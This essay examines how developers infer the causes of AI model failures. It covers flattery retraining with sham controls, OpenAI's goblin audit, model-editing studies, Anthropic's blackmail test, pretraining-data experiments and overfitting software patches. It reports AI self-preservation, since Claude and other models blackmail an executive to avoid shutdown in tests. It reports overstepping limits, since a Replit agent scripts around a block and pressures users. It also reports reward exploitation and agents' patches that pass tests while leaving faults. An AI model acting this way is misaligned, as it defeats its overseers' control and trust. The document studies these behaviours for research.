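Before retraining, the model passes judgment in 60% of replies, and 15% of those judgments open with an undeserved compliment, so the overall rate is 60% × 15% = 9%. The retrained model is more cautious and passes judgment in 40% of replies. Its replies are also shorter, and 6% of its judgments open with an undeserved compliment. The new rate is 40% × 6% = 2.4%, a fall of 73%.

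The engineers may also have a separate test of approval-seeking, and its score may have dropped sharply. They would then correctly observe that the suspected mechanism weakened and the failure nearly disappeared in the same run. But if they had changed approval-seeking alone, the flattery rate would have stayed at 9%.

### Sham retraining

Medical trials use dummy pills to control for the placebo effect. The equivalent for models is sham retraining, which means training for the same number of steps on data unrelated to the suspected cause. The engineers could start from the same copy of the chatbot and train it on short, carefully worded answers about geography.

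Suppose the sham-trained model passes judgment in 42% of replies and opens 7% of those with an undeserved compliment, for a flattery rate of 2.9%. The real retraining lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and the sham lowered it by 6.1. Only half a point could be due to the candor of the examples, and that may be within the normal variation between training runs. To measure that variation, the engineers would need to repeat both runs several times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples.

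The comparison with a sham can change the conclusion considerably. In the earlier example, a success that was 90% likely under the right diagnosis and 60% likely under a wrong one raised the engineers' belief only from 30% to 39%. If the diagnosis is wrong, the real retraining works by the same general effects as the sham, so the two will usually succeed or fail together. Suppose the 90% and the 60% divide like this:

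| Result | Probability if diagnosis is right | Probability if diagnosis is wrong | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real retraining works, sham fails | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| Real retraining works, sham works too | 30% | 55% | 19% |

The same success can raise the engineers' belief to 84% or lower it to 19%. The diagnosis may still be right when the sham works, because a reward can produce a habit that almost any later training would remove. In that case retraining cannot test the diagnosis, and the engineers need other evidence.

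Developers have to design a sham carefully. If the geography answers are much longer than the candid ones, the comparison will partly measure length. Length explained much of the apparent recovery that Rao, Gong and colleagues first saw. If the geography answers are frank about disputed borders, they may teach candor too. For a fix that removes something, such as the thumbs-up reward, the closest control is an identical run that keeps the reward. Without such controls, developers can easily mistake a general effect of training for a specific one, since even unrelated harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment.

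### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI based its diagnosis of why its model mentioned goblins on an audit, not on retraining, so the evidence can be judged separately from the fix. The company first checked for the word in November 2025, after a safety researcher noticed a few goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include them in a review of the model's verbal tics. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "goblin" had risen more. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for a cause only after mentions of the creatures became more common in GPT-5.4.

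The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI reasoned that a word spreading from the internet would have been more evenly distributed. This was good evidence that the Nerdy prompt triggered the habit, but the prompt asked for playful language and emphasized how strange the world is, so it might have led to a few goblin mentions without any special training.

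OpenAI already suspected its personality training, and its staff used Codex for the audit that identified the Nerdy reward signal. The audit compared answers to the same task, so the signal could not have favored answers that mentioned creatures simply because it favored questions about folklore. It favored those answers in 76.2% of the datasets, while a signal with no such bias would do so in about half.

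OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 in favor, and the probability of 16 or more by chance is about 1.3%. Luck is a poor explanation even if OpenAI checked many signals, because the signal that stood out was the one for the personality where the goblins clustered.

The audit couldn't show exactly what the signal rewarded. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI says the signal rewarded a playful style that sometimes included the creature words. "The reward favored goblins" is therefore ambiguous, as "lowering cholesterol" is. If playfulness earned the reward, training could have spread another tic just as easily. OpenAI did find other overused creatures in the data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

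The company applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it took the matching rise in mentions without the prompt as a sign that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would any influence on all of the model's answers, such as a different reward signal that favored vivid metaphors. A comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward could have distinguished the two explanations.

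The fix could not test the Nerdy reward alone, because OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. The filter would make mentions of goblins rarer whether the habit came from that reward, another reward or the answers that human writers had supplied. In Woodward's terms, the filter has a route to the outcome that bypasses the suspected cause. If a later model stopped mentioning goblins, the fix would have succeeded, but this would provide little evidence about whether the reward caused the habit.

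OpenAI had good reason to do both. If it had removed only the reward, the next model might have learned the habit from earlier models' answers in its fine-tuning data, and the engineers might have wrongly concluded that the reward was not the cause. Doing both was most likely to end the problem, but it was a poor test of the cause, as was OpenAI's earlier rollback of the whole GPT-4o update.

Retiring the Nerdy personality was also a weak test. If its users had moved to other personalities and received ordinary answers, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about 66%, whatever had taught the model to use the word. The rise in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, is strong evidence that the model no longer needed the personality's prompt to use the word. The rise doesn't show whether the reward or the recycled answers had the larger effect, because the company hadn't found either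 when that model's training began.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins. Anyone can run the same tasks with and without that instruction to measure its effect. This is a much cleaner intervention than retraining, but it tests only the countermeasure, not the diagnosis.

### Aiming at one part of the network

If retraining is fat-handed because it changes so many parameters, developers might do better to find the part of the network responsible for a behavior and change only that part. But a 2023 experiment on factual knowledge gave strong reason to doubt that a successful edit confirms that the part was responsible.

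Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters arranged in 28 layers, which process the text one after another. They located facts with a method called causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Ask the model to complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
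2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy sentence again, but copy in the model's internal state from the original run at a few neighboring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the parameters of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its designers had chosen layer 6 for GPT-J because tracing pointed to the early layers on average. If an edit works best where the model stores a fact, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing located there.

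The team tested 652 facts that the model knew, and found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) at one layer between the tracing result and how well the edit worked. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%. Such an edit works almost regardless of where the model stores the fact, so its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for any claim about the location.

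Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to see whether tracing would better predict editing success. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the right answer to a noisy sentence, a task that closely imitates tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They suggested that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change takes effect, so a successful edit may add no evidence that the model carries the fact at the edited layer. They cautioned that they had tested only short factual sentences and two fairly small models.

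*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) later found a similar gap in models that write the wrong plus or minus sign in linear algebra and calculus. All five models tested chose the sign in identifiable late layers, along a single direction in their internal activity. The same intervention at those layers controlled the sign 4% of the time in one model and 93% in another. In some models, several components wrote the same sign, or later layers restored it after the intervention. The direction also represented minus signs in general, not mistaken ones specifically. A developer could therefore have found the right location in the 4% model and still seen the fix fail.

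The experiments in *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) pushed a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, first weakly and then more strongly. Knowing where the model represented the information did little to predict whether the stronger push would work. The response to the weak push predicted it much better, with scores between 0.80 and 0.83 for three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers can use this response to choose a fix, but it doesn't identify the cause of the misbehavior, just as relief from a small dose of a painkiller doesn't identify the cause of the pain.

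Interventions inside the network can also be fat-handed. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that replacing part of a model's internal state with values from elsewhere often produces a state the model would not normally reach. In their simplest example, the state is two numbers, and all normal states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first number from the normal state at the far right of the circle with the second number from the one at the top gives a state r√2 from the center, outside the circle.

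An abnormal state may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use, and this pathway may happen to produce the behavior the experimenter predicted. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation. Grant and colleagues built small artificial networks where this happens. In real models, they found that three common methods shifted the states by more than the normal variation, though they stressed that this does not make the earlier findings wrong. They also adapted a training penalty that keeps the altered states closer to normal ones.

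According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, interventions such as removing a component can support claims about how that edit changes a measured behavior over a set of prompts. For example, developers could claim that switching off a component cut flattery by half on their 500 test prompts. The claim that this component is why the model flatters people goes further, and would need evidence that the component plays the same role in the unedited model.

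Knowing where a failure arises can still help in fixing it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of training AI agents on the same corrections from an overseer. Localized editing adjusted only the layers that the researchers had identified as causing the agent's failures, while the other method was ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen, an open model, localized editing trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left the overseer slightly more to correct (a score of 0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to what the agent already did well. The paper calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage", and its results varied across five families of models.

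Comparing training on the located layers with training on all the layers shows whether narrow training is worthwhile. To learn whether the location matters, developers would also need to train an equally small set of layers elsewhere in the network. If that worked equally well, as it usually did for the facts in GPT-J, the success of the narrow fix would not show that they had found the source of the failures.

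## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail in tests?

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it had trained its Claude models to stop blackmailing people in tests. It also said it believed the behavior had come from internet text about evil AI, and some news reports treated this as settled. The training results are good evidence about what stops the blackmail but much weaker evidence about where it came from. Another team had already tested the role of text about AI more directly, by training new models from scratch on data without it.

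### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a test in which a model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company. In the best-known version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is shifting toward a more global strategy, and that an executive named Kyle will shut Alex down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has the new goals. Alex also learns that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off Alex's other options with emails implying that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the CEO or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him.

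Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved, but either one alone was enough to trigger misbehavior. These comparisons show what triggers the misbehavior, but not why a model responds with blackmail.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude Opus 4 did, but GPT-4.1 did so in 80% of runs, GPT-4o in 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so stories about AI probably don't explain these differences. Later training may explain them, or some models may not have noticed that they could use the affair for blackmail. The stories could still be one of several things that a model needs before it will blackmail anyone.

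### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post from Anthropic, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior (the reward explanation).
- Other training, such as practice at difficult tasks, had taught Claude something that generalized badly (the generalization explanation).
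- Safety training had gaps, so in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on habits from pretraining (the gap explanation).

The researchers concluded that the gap explanation was largely right. The vast majority of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools. In the blackmail test, Claude worked alone and could send emails. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act.

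This explanation combines two claims, that safety training was too narrow and that the bad habit came from pretraining. Evidence for the first does not show where the habit came from. Better safety training might also stop the blackmail if the reward or generalization explanation were true, because it could teach Claude to resist a habit from any source. Under all three explanations, a good enough fix should therefore work.

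### What the successful training shows

The team tried many kinds of added training. In most cases they started from Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. For the experiment with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, they started from a different model and reported only the blackmail rate.

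| Training added | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in scenarios much like the tests (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals in such scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 22% | 19% |
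| Documents about the constitution, plus stories about well-behaved AI | 65% | 19% |

The first result is surprising. About 10,000 training examples showed an AI resisting a temptation much like the one in the tests, yet training on them removed only a third of the misbehavior. If Claude had simply lacked examples of good behavior in these situations, the training should have worked better.

To get better examples, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the system prompt while Claude was writing its responses, then deleted them before training on the result. Claude still resisted the temptation, but now it usually explained why giving in would be wrong. Because the scenarios and decisions were so similar in both sets of examples, the drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that the reasoning made the training more effective, but not that missing reasoning had caused the blackmail.

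The advice examples were much less like the tests. In them, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In one, a security engineer asked whether to loosen a rule that required human approval. Yet 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. In the last step of preparing the chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, misbehavior fell only to 19%.

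The version without rewriting works somewhat like sham retraining. It used the same kind of conversation but barely reduced the misbehavior, so the full version succeeded because of what the rewritten answers taught, not because of retraining in general. Developers can therefore be fairly confident about why this fix works, but the same answers might have worked just as well on a model that had learned blackmail from a badly designed reward. Training on the test-like scenarios also resembled an overfitting patch in software, because it reduced misbehavior in the tests without improving results on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behavior.

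The documents give more direct evidence about the cause. The researchers took a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, and trained it on invented articles about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI that behaves well, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only difficult conversations with users. Blackmail still fell from 65% to 19%, so training on text about AI can affect how a model acts in a very different setting. This result would be somewhat less likely if pretraining had little influence on the behavior.

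The result still fits the other explanations, because good documents could outweigh a bad habit from any source. It is also unclear what in the documents mattered. An early experiment used 14 million tokens of stories, but the comparison model was trained without them rather than on an equal amount of unrelated fiction, so any extra text might have had the same effect. Later results make that unlikely, because larger sets of documents worked better and some kinds worked better than others. The team suspected that stories showing psychologically healthy characters were important, but said that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

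#### Changing the name or adding tools

The best evidence for a gap in safety training came from an experiment that didn't retrain the model. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI it was playing. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. If post-training had taught the Claude character to misbehave, the name Claude should have increased misbehavior. The result suggests instead that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character, and that the model lost some of it when playing another character.

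But this experiment tested sabotage, not blackmail, and the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. It also couldn't show where the other characters' behavior came from. A model playing an AI with an unfamiliar name might draw on stories about evil AI, on stories about ruthless people, or on what it learned while practicing difficult tasks.

Another experiment supports the idea that the safety training was too narrow. The researchers took safety tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, and added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it. Models trained on a mix that included these tasks improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, though only slightly. Because little else changed, this is a cleaner comparison than most of the retraining experiments.

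### What the reinforcement learning run could rule out

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for signs that post-training had caused the misbehavior. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained each with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. The versions that started out better behaved still behaved better than the others afterward, and even the baseline version improved. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account from Anthropic, describes a similar run on a small model, in which misbehavior fell slightly and leveled off early. The researchers took the improvement as evidence against both the reward explanation and the generalization explanation.

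The run's result is reasonable evidence against the reward explanation. If the safety rewards had been teaching Claude to blackmail people, more training on them should have made the problem worse. But the run included only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it left out the other training that would be the cause under the generalization explanation.

Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third. Suppose also that misbehavior would fall during such a run 20% of the time if the reward explanation were true, and 85% of the time if either of the others were. If misbehavior does fall, the probability of the reward explanation drops to about 11%, while the generalization and gap explanations each rise to about 45%.

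The four models had learned from example answers before the run, and for some of them these were mainly about everyday uses such as math and coding. Any harm from those examples would have been part of the starting rate, so comparing changes during the run could not detect it. The run did not include reinforcement learning on coding and math tasks, which might reward a model for succeeding by any means. The team could test the effect of these tasks by training one copy of a model with them and another without. Kutasov and colleagues describe this kind of ablation as a normal step when they suspect a particular task, but they didn't report one for the blackmail.

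The public account lists only two explanations for the blackmail: misaligned rewards in post-training, and habits from pretraining that post-training failed to discourage. A reader could easily conclude that the run ruled out all of post-training as a cause, when it tested only the safety part.

One detail gives the reward explanation some support. The team tried choosing refusals with its preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, and this worked worse than the method that had reduced misbehavior to 15%. They think the preference model used at the time was bad at scoring what an AI should do in these situations. It could therefore have rewarded bad behavior, though only rarely, because so little of the safety training involved an AI taking actions.

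There is also a serious argument for the generalization explanation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that pretraining has a minority influence on a model's values and that practice at hard problems would matter more over time. It expected such practice to teach models to value success and seek power. Its example was an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. The agent put its task ahead of its instructions, as Alex does in the blackmail test, but the incident doesn't show which training taught it to.

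### From pretraining habits to evil AI

Anthropic said on social media that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This went further than the main conclusion of the technical post, which was that safety training had left gaps that pretraining habits filled. The post also includes a more cautious version of the claim, that the model most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

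To support the public statement, the experiments would also have to show that the habits came from text about evil AI and not from other text. None of them compared the two. The experiments with stories about good AI come closest, but a model can learn good behavior from fiction even if it didn't learn bad behavior from it.

The stronger statement spread quickly. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic thought fictional stories were the reason for the blackmail, although "internet text" also includes essays and research papers on the dangers of AI. The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do." Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentioned both the technical post and the social media thread, and attributed the claim to Anthropic. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a post on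 an economics blog, quoted the statement and added that the social return to a positive view of the world had never been higher.

In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lermen (2026) objected to the statement. He uses "hyperstition" for the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. Lermen accepted that models pick up habits from pretraining, but saw little support for the claim that this one came from text about evil AI. He noted that the most effective training in Anthropic's research had taught ethical reasoning through advice, not stories. He also worried that the claim would discourage people from writing about AI risks and shift responsibility from AI companies to their critics.

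One commenter replied that Lermen was confusing why the original Claude blackmailed people with how to stop it, since the advice could be the best fix even if stories were the cause. The commenter also argued that the success of the positive stories was evidence about the cause, because it showed that pretraining habits still affected the model after standard post-training. The commenter is right that the advice's greater success does not count against the stories as a cause. But the success of the positive stories only makes the evil ones a plausible cause.

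Lermen answered with two other theories that fit the same results. In one, Claude had read many stories of people blackmailing people, noticed that the scenario was full of details, such as the affair, that make sense only if someone uses them, and acted like a resentful employee about to lose a job. In the other, reinforcement learning had given Claude a weak drive for power, and it knew from its general knowledge that blackmail would help. Under either theory, a large amount of training on positive stories could overwhelm the tendency to blackmail.

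The other experiments don't rule these theories out. Changing the AI's name could just as easily have made the model act more like a human employee as more like a fictional AI. The positive stories described the inner thoughts of calm and considerate characters, so they could have weakened habits learned from human characters as well as from fictional AIs. Lermen conceded that the results fit Anthropic's claim and so were some evidence for it, but thought they were too weak to justify believing it.

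Other commenters disagreed about how seriously to take the statement. One called it speculation, posted in a reply to the main announcement, that Anthropic had probably not expected to go viral. Another found the supporting evidence only in the technical post, which Anthropic had linked at the end of its thread. A defender of the research thought text about evil AI was a plausible influence, but expected that the contrived scenario and the model's willingness to play a role also mattered a lot.

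These disagreements affect what developers should do next. If text about evil AI caused the blackmail, they could filter it out of the training data. If stories about people blackmailing each other caused it, that filter would miss them. If reinforcement learning on difficult tasks caused it, the problem could grow as companies do more of this training, however carefully they choose the pretraining text.

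### Removing text about AI

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which the AI Futures Project discussed in 2025, researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often exploits flaws in its rewards, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy exploited such flaws more often on a difficult task, which shows that text about AI can change behavior. But the documents were far more prominent in that experiment than scattered stories are in ordinary pretraining, and most later training on the model's behavior largely removed the effect. The AI Futures Project took this as a sign that such text rarely matters much in practice. The gap explanation could still be true, because it concerns situations that safety training missed.

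Removing the suspected text from pretraining tests more directly whether models' usual training text contributes to their misbehavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, at around $35,000 per model, and varied only the text about AI.

For the test, they wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions. The misaligned one would typically help the AI protect itself or gain power. For 2,671 of the questions, they had other models generate thousands of documents each about an AI in a similar situation, including news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction. In one set of documents the AI chose the aligned action, and in the other it chose the misaligned one. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining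 1,503 questions and used them as held-out cases. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned documents added only late in training | 67% to 74% | 60% to 68% |
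| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned documents added throughout | 4% | 4% |

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions and by 18 on the held-out set. For these models, those drops are the best available estimate of how much ordinary text about AI contributed to the misaligned choices. More than half of those choices remain unexplained. Some are probably guesses, since a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time.

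The estimate covers all text about AI, not only stories about evil AI. The researchers wanted to miss as little as possible, so their filter removed any document that named an AI company, used common technical terms, or portrayed robots or other intelligent beings negatively. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including part of a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of training on frightening stories from the effect of training on any text about AI.

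Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate from 45% to 51% and made no difference on the held-out questions. The effect may have been small because the model had already read ordinary text about AI, so the extra documents added little new information. When the researchers added such documents only late in training, the rate rose sharply on both sets of questions. The effect of adding text therefore depends on when it is added and what the model has already read, so it does not measure how much the original text contributed.

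#### Why the strongest cure is not the largest cause

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, reducing misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, a drop of 36 points. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by only 14 points, so the size of a fix's effect does not measure how much of the misbehavior its target caused.

The aligned documents did much more than cancel out the harm from other text about AI. When the researchers added them to the pretraining of a model that had read almost nothing else about AI, and so had very little bad text to counteract, misaligned choices still fell from 31% to 4%. The documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about 8 in the model trained on ordinary text and about 10 in the model trained on filtered text. On the held-out questions, the factors were about 10 and 7. The documents worked roughly as well whether or not the suspected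 cause was present, so their success can't show how much of the problem that cause created.

Saying that the models misbehaved because they had read too few documents about well-behaved AI would repeat the mistake that Lacasse and Leo illustrated with aspirin.

The aligned documents also closely resembled the test. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 of them for each question in the first set, and each described the choice an AI should make in such a situation. When they instead used long stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the models improved much less. The researchers think the similarity between the documents and the test questions may explain most of this difference. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it tested larger models and combined the stories with documents about the constitution.

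Post-training changed the results, which matters for Claude because it had been through far more post-training than these models. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, then asked the first set of questions again. Without a system prompt, the model that had read misaligned documents throughout pretraining now chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text, though it had done worse than that model before post-training. The researchers suggested that a model with more experience of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it. Models that had read misaligned documents only late in pretraining still did worse than the ordinary model, choosing the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

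The benefit of removing text about AI also shrank. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, only four points less than the ordinary model. The model with aligned documents still chose it much less often, 13% of the time. When the system prompt told the models they were AI assistants, the gap between the filtered and ordinary models was ten points.

The study trained only one model for each condition, and its error estimates cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than deciding what to do with a company's email. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the team wrote that self-fulfilling misalignment is probably real but that it is unclear whether it is the most important risk.

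The study makes it more plausible that text about AI contributed to Claude's blackmail, but it can't show how much. A direct test would require three models closer to Claude's size. One would be trained without text about evil AI, another without stories of people blackmailing each other, and the third without either, in case each kind of text is enough on its own to teach the behavior. Each model would then need Claude's usual post-training and the blackmail test.

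## Why can a patch pass its tests and leave the fault in place?

Anthropic's training on near-copies of its blackmail test worked like what software researchers call an overfitting patch, which passes the available tests without repairing the underlying fault. Software is a good place to study this problem because researchers can write new tests for a patched program and often have the developers' own repair for comparison. Much of the evidence comes from automated program repair, in which a tool searches for a patch.

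### How a repair tool searches

Many repair tools use a method known as generate-and-validate:

1. The tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the fault. The others pass, and the tool uses them to check that a patch doesn't break anything else.
2. It looks for suspicious statements, such as those that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones.
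3. It generates candidate edits to those statements. GenProg, a well-known early tool, deletes statements or copies in others from elsewhere in the same program.
4. It runs the tests on each candidate and accepts one that passes them all.

The tests are the tool's only information about what the program should do. Suppose a bank's program has this function, with two tests:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
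    if amount >= balance:              # fault: should be >
        raise ValueError("not enough money")
    return balance - amount

assert withdraw(100, 30) == 70         # passes
assert withdraw(100, 100) == 0         # fails
```

Customers cannot withdraw their whole balance, because the check uses "greater than or equal to" where it should use "greater than". A repair tool might try deleting the check:

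```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - amount
```

Both tests now pass, and a customer with $100 can withdraw $500. Neither test includes an attempt to overdraw an account, so this patch and the correct one would both pass. The patch's success suggests that the fault is somewhere in the check but doesn't show what the fault is.

The more edits a repair tool tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will pass the tests. Suppose a tool tries 1,000 edits, of which one is correct, and each wrong edit has a 1% chance of passing. About ten wrong edits will pass along with the correct one, so an edit that passes has about a one in 11 chance of being correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, including one by Long and Rinard of two later repair tools. Among the edits those tools could make, wrong ones that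 passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

### Rechecking GenProg

GenProg's developers had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran its patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE, to check first whether they actually passed the tests and then whether they were correct. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, making a function return early, or deleting a statement.

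| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a patch that really passes the tests | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported fixes came from errors in the testing setup. The script that tested patches to PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and did not check the image.

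Even the patches that really passed were mostly wrong. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Often only the test that exposed the fault used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made every test pass. A libtiff patch deleted a badly written safety check, as in the bank example, and brought back a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.

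Kali is roughly the program-repair equivalent of sham retraining. It cannot write new logic, yet it found passing patches for at least as many defects as the more sophisticated tools. GenProg, AE and Kali each found a correct patch for only one in nine of the defects for which they had a passing patch. Passing the tests was therefore poor evidence that a tool had repaired the defect.

Qi and colleagues found that Kali's patches still often pinpointed the exact lines that needed to change. A developer could use the deletion as an experiment to learn where to look, but shipping it would introduce a new fault.

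The team also reran GenProg with a corrected setup and extra tests that its earlier wrong patches failed. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced no patches at all. The better tests ruled out wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to a correct one. One likely reason is that its possible edits included a correct patch for very few of the defects.

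### Tests the patch was not built to pass

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting with held-out tests, which the repair tool never runs while it searches for a patch. The 998 faulty programs were student submissions from an introductory course. Each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's description, and a program generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers let GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) use one set and judged the patches with the other.

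By definition, every accepted patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The tools did better when given more of the instructor's tests. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to repair it.

The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built using the instructor's tests did fairly well on the generated tests, but patches built using the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's. Tests derived from one correct solution can run every line of it and still fail to check much of what the assignment required.

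The students overfit about as much as the tools did. They could submit their work as often as they liked and saw only how many of the instructor's tests passed. The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the exact figures may not apply to large software.

### AI agents on SWE-bench

Language models now write most of the patches in this kind of research, usually as agents that read a project's code, edit files and run programs. Researchers often measure their skill with SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a patch. The benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen, mostly from the developers' own repair. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks checked by human reviewers.

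Hidden tests should make overfitting harder, but they can also be weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their repair. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

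They then used a language model to write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' repair, or the reverse. They found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference in behavior isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about 51. Assuming the 77 were typical of the 260, they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

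One of the wrong patches is much like the bank example. SymPy, a mathematics program, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In a mode that postpones calculations, it also rejected ordinary points, because a function in the check returned a value that always counted as "yes". The developers corrected the check. The agent's patch turned it off in that mode, which removed the reported error but also made SymPy accept points it should reject.

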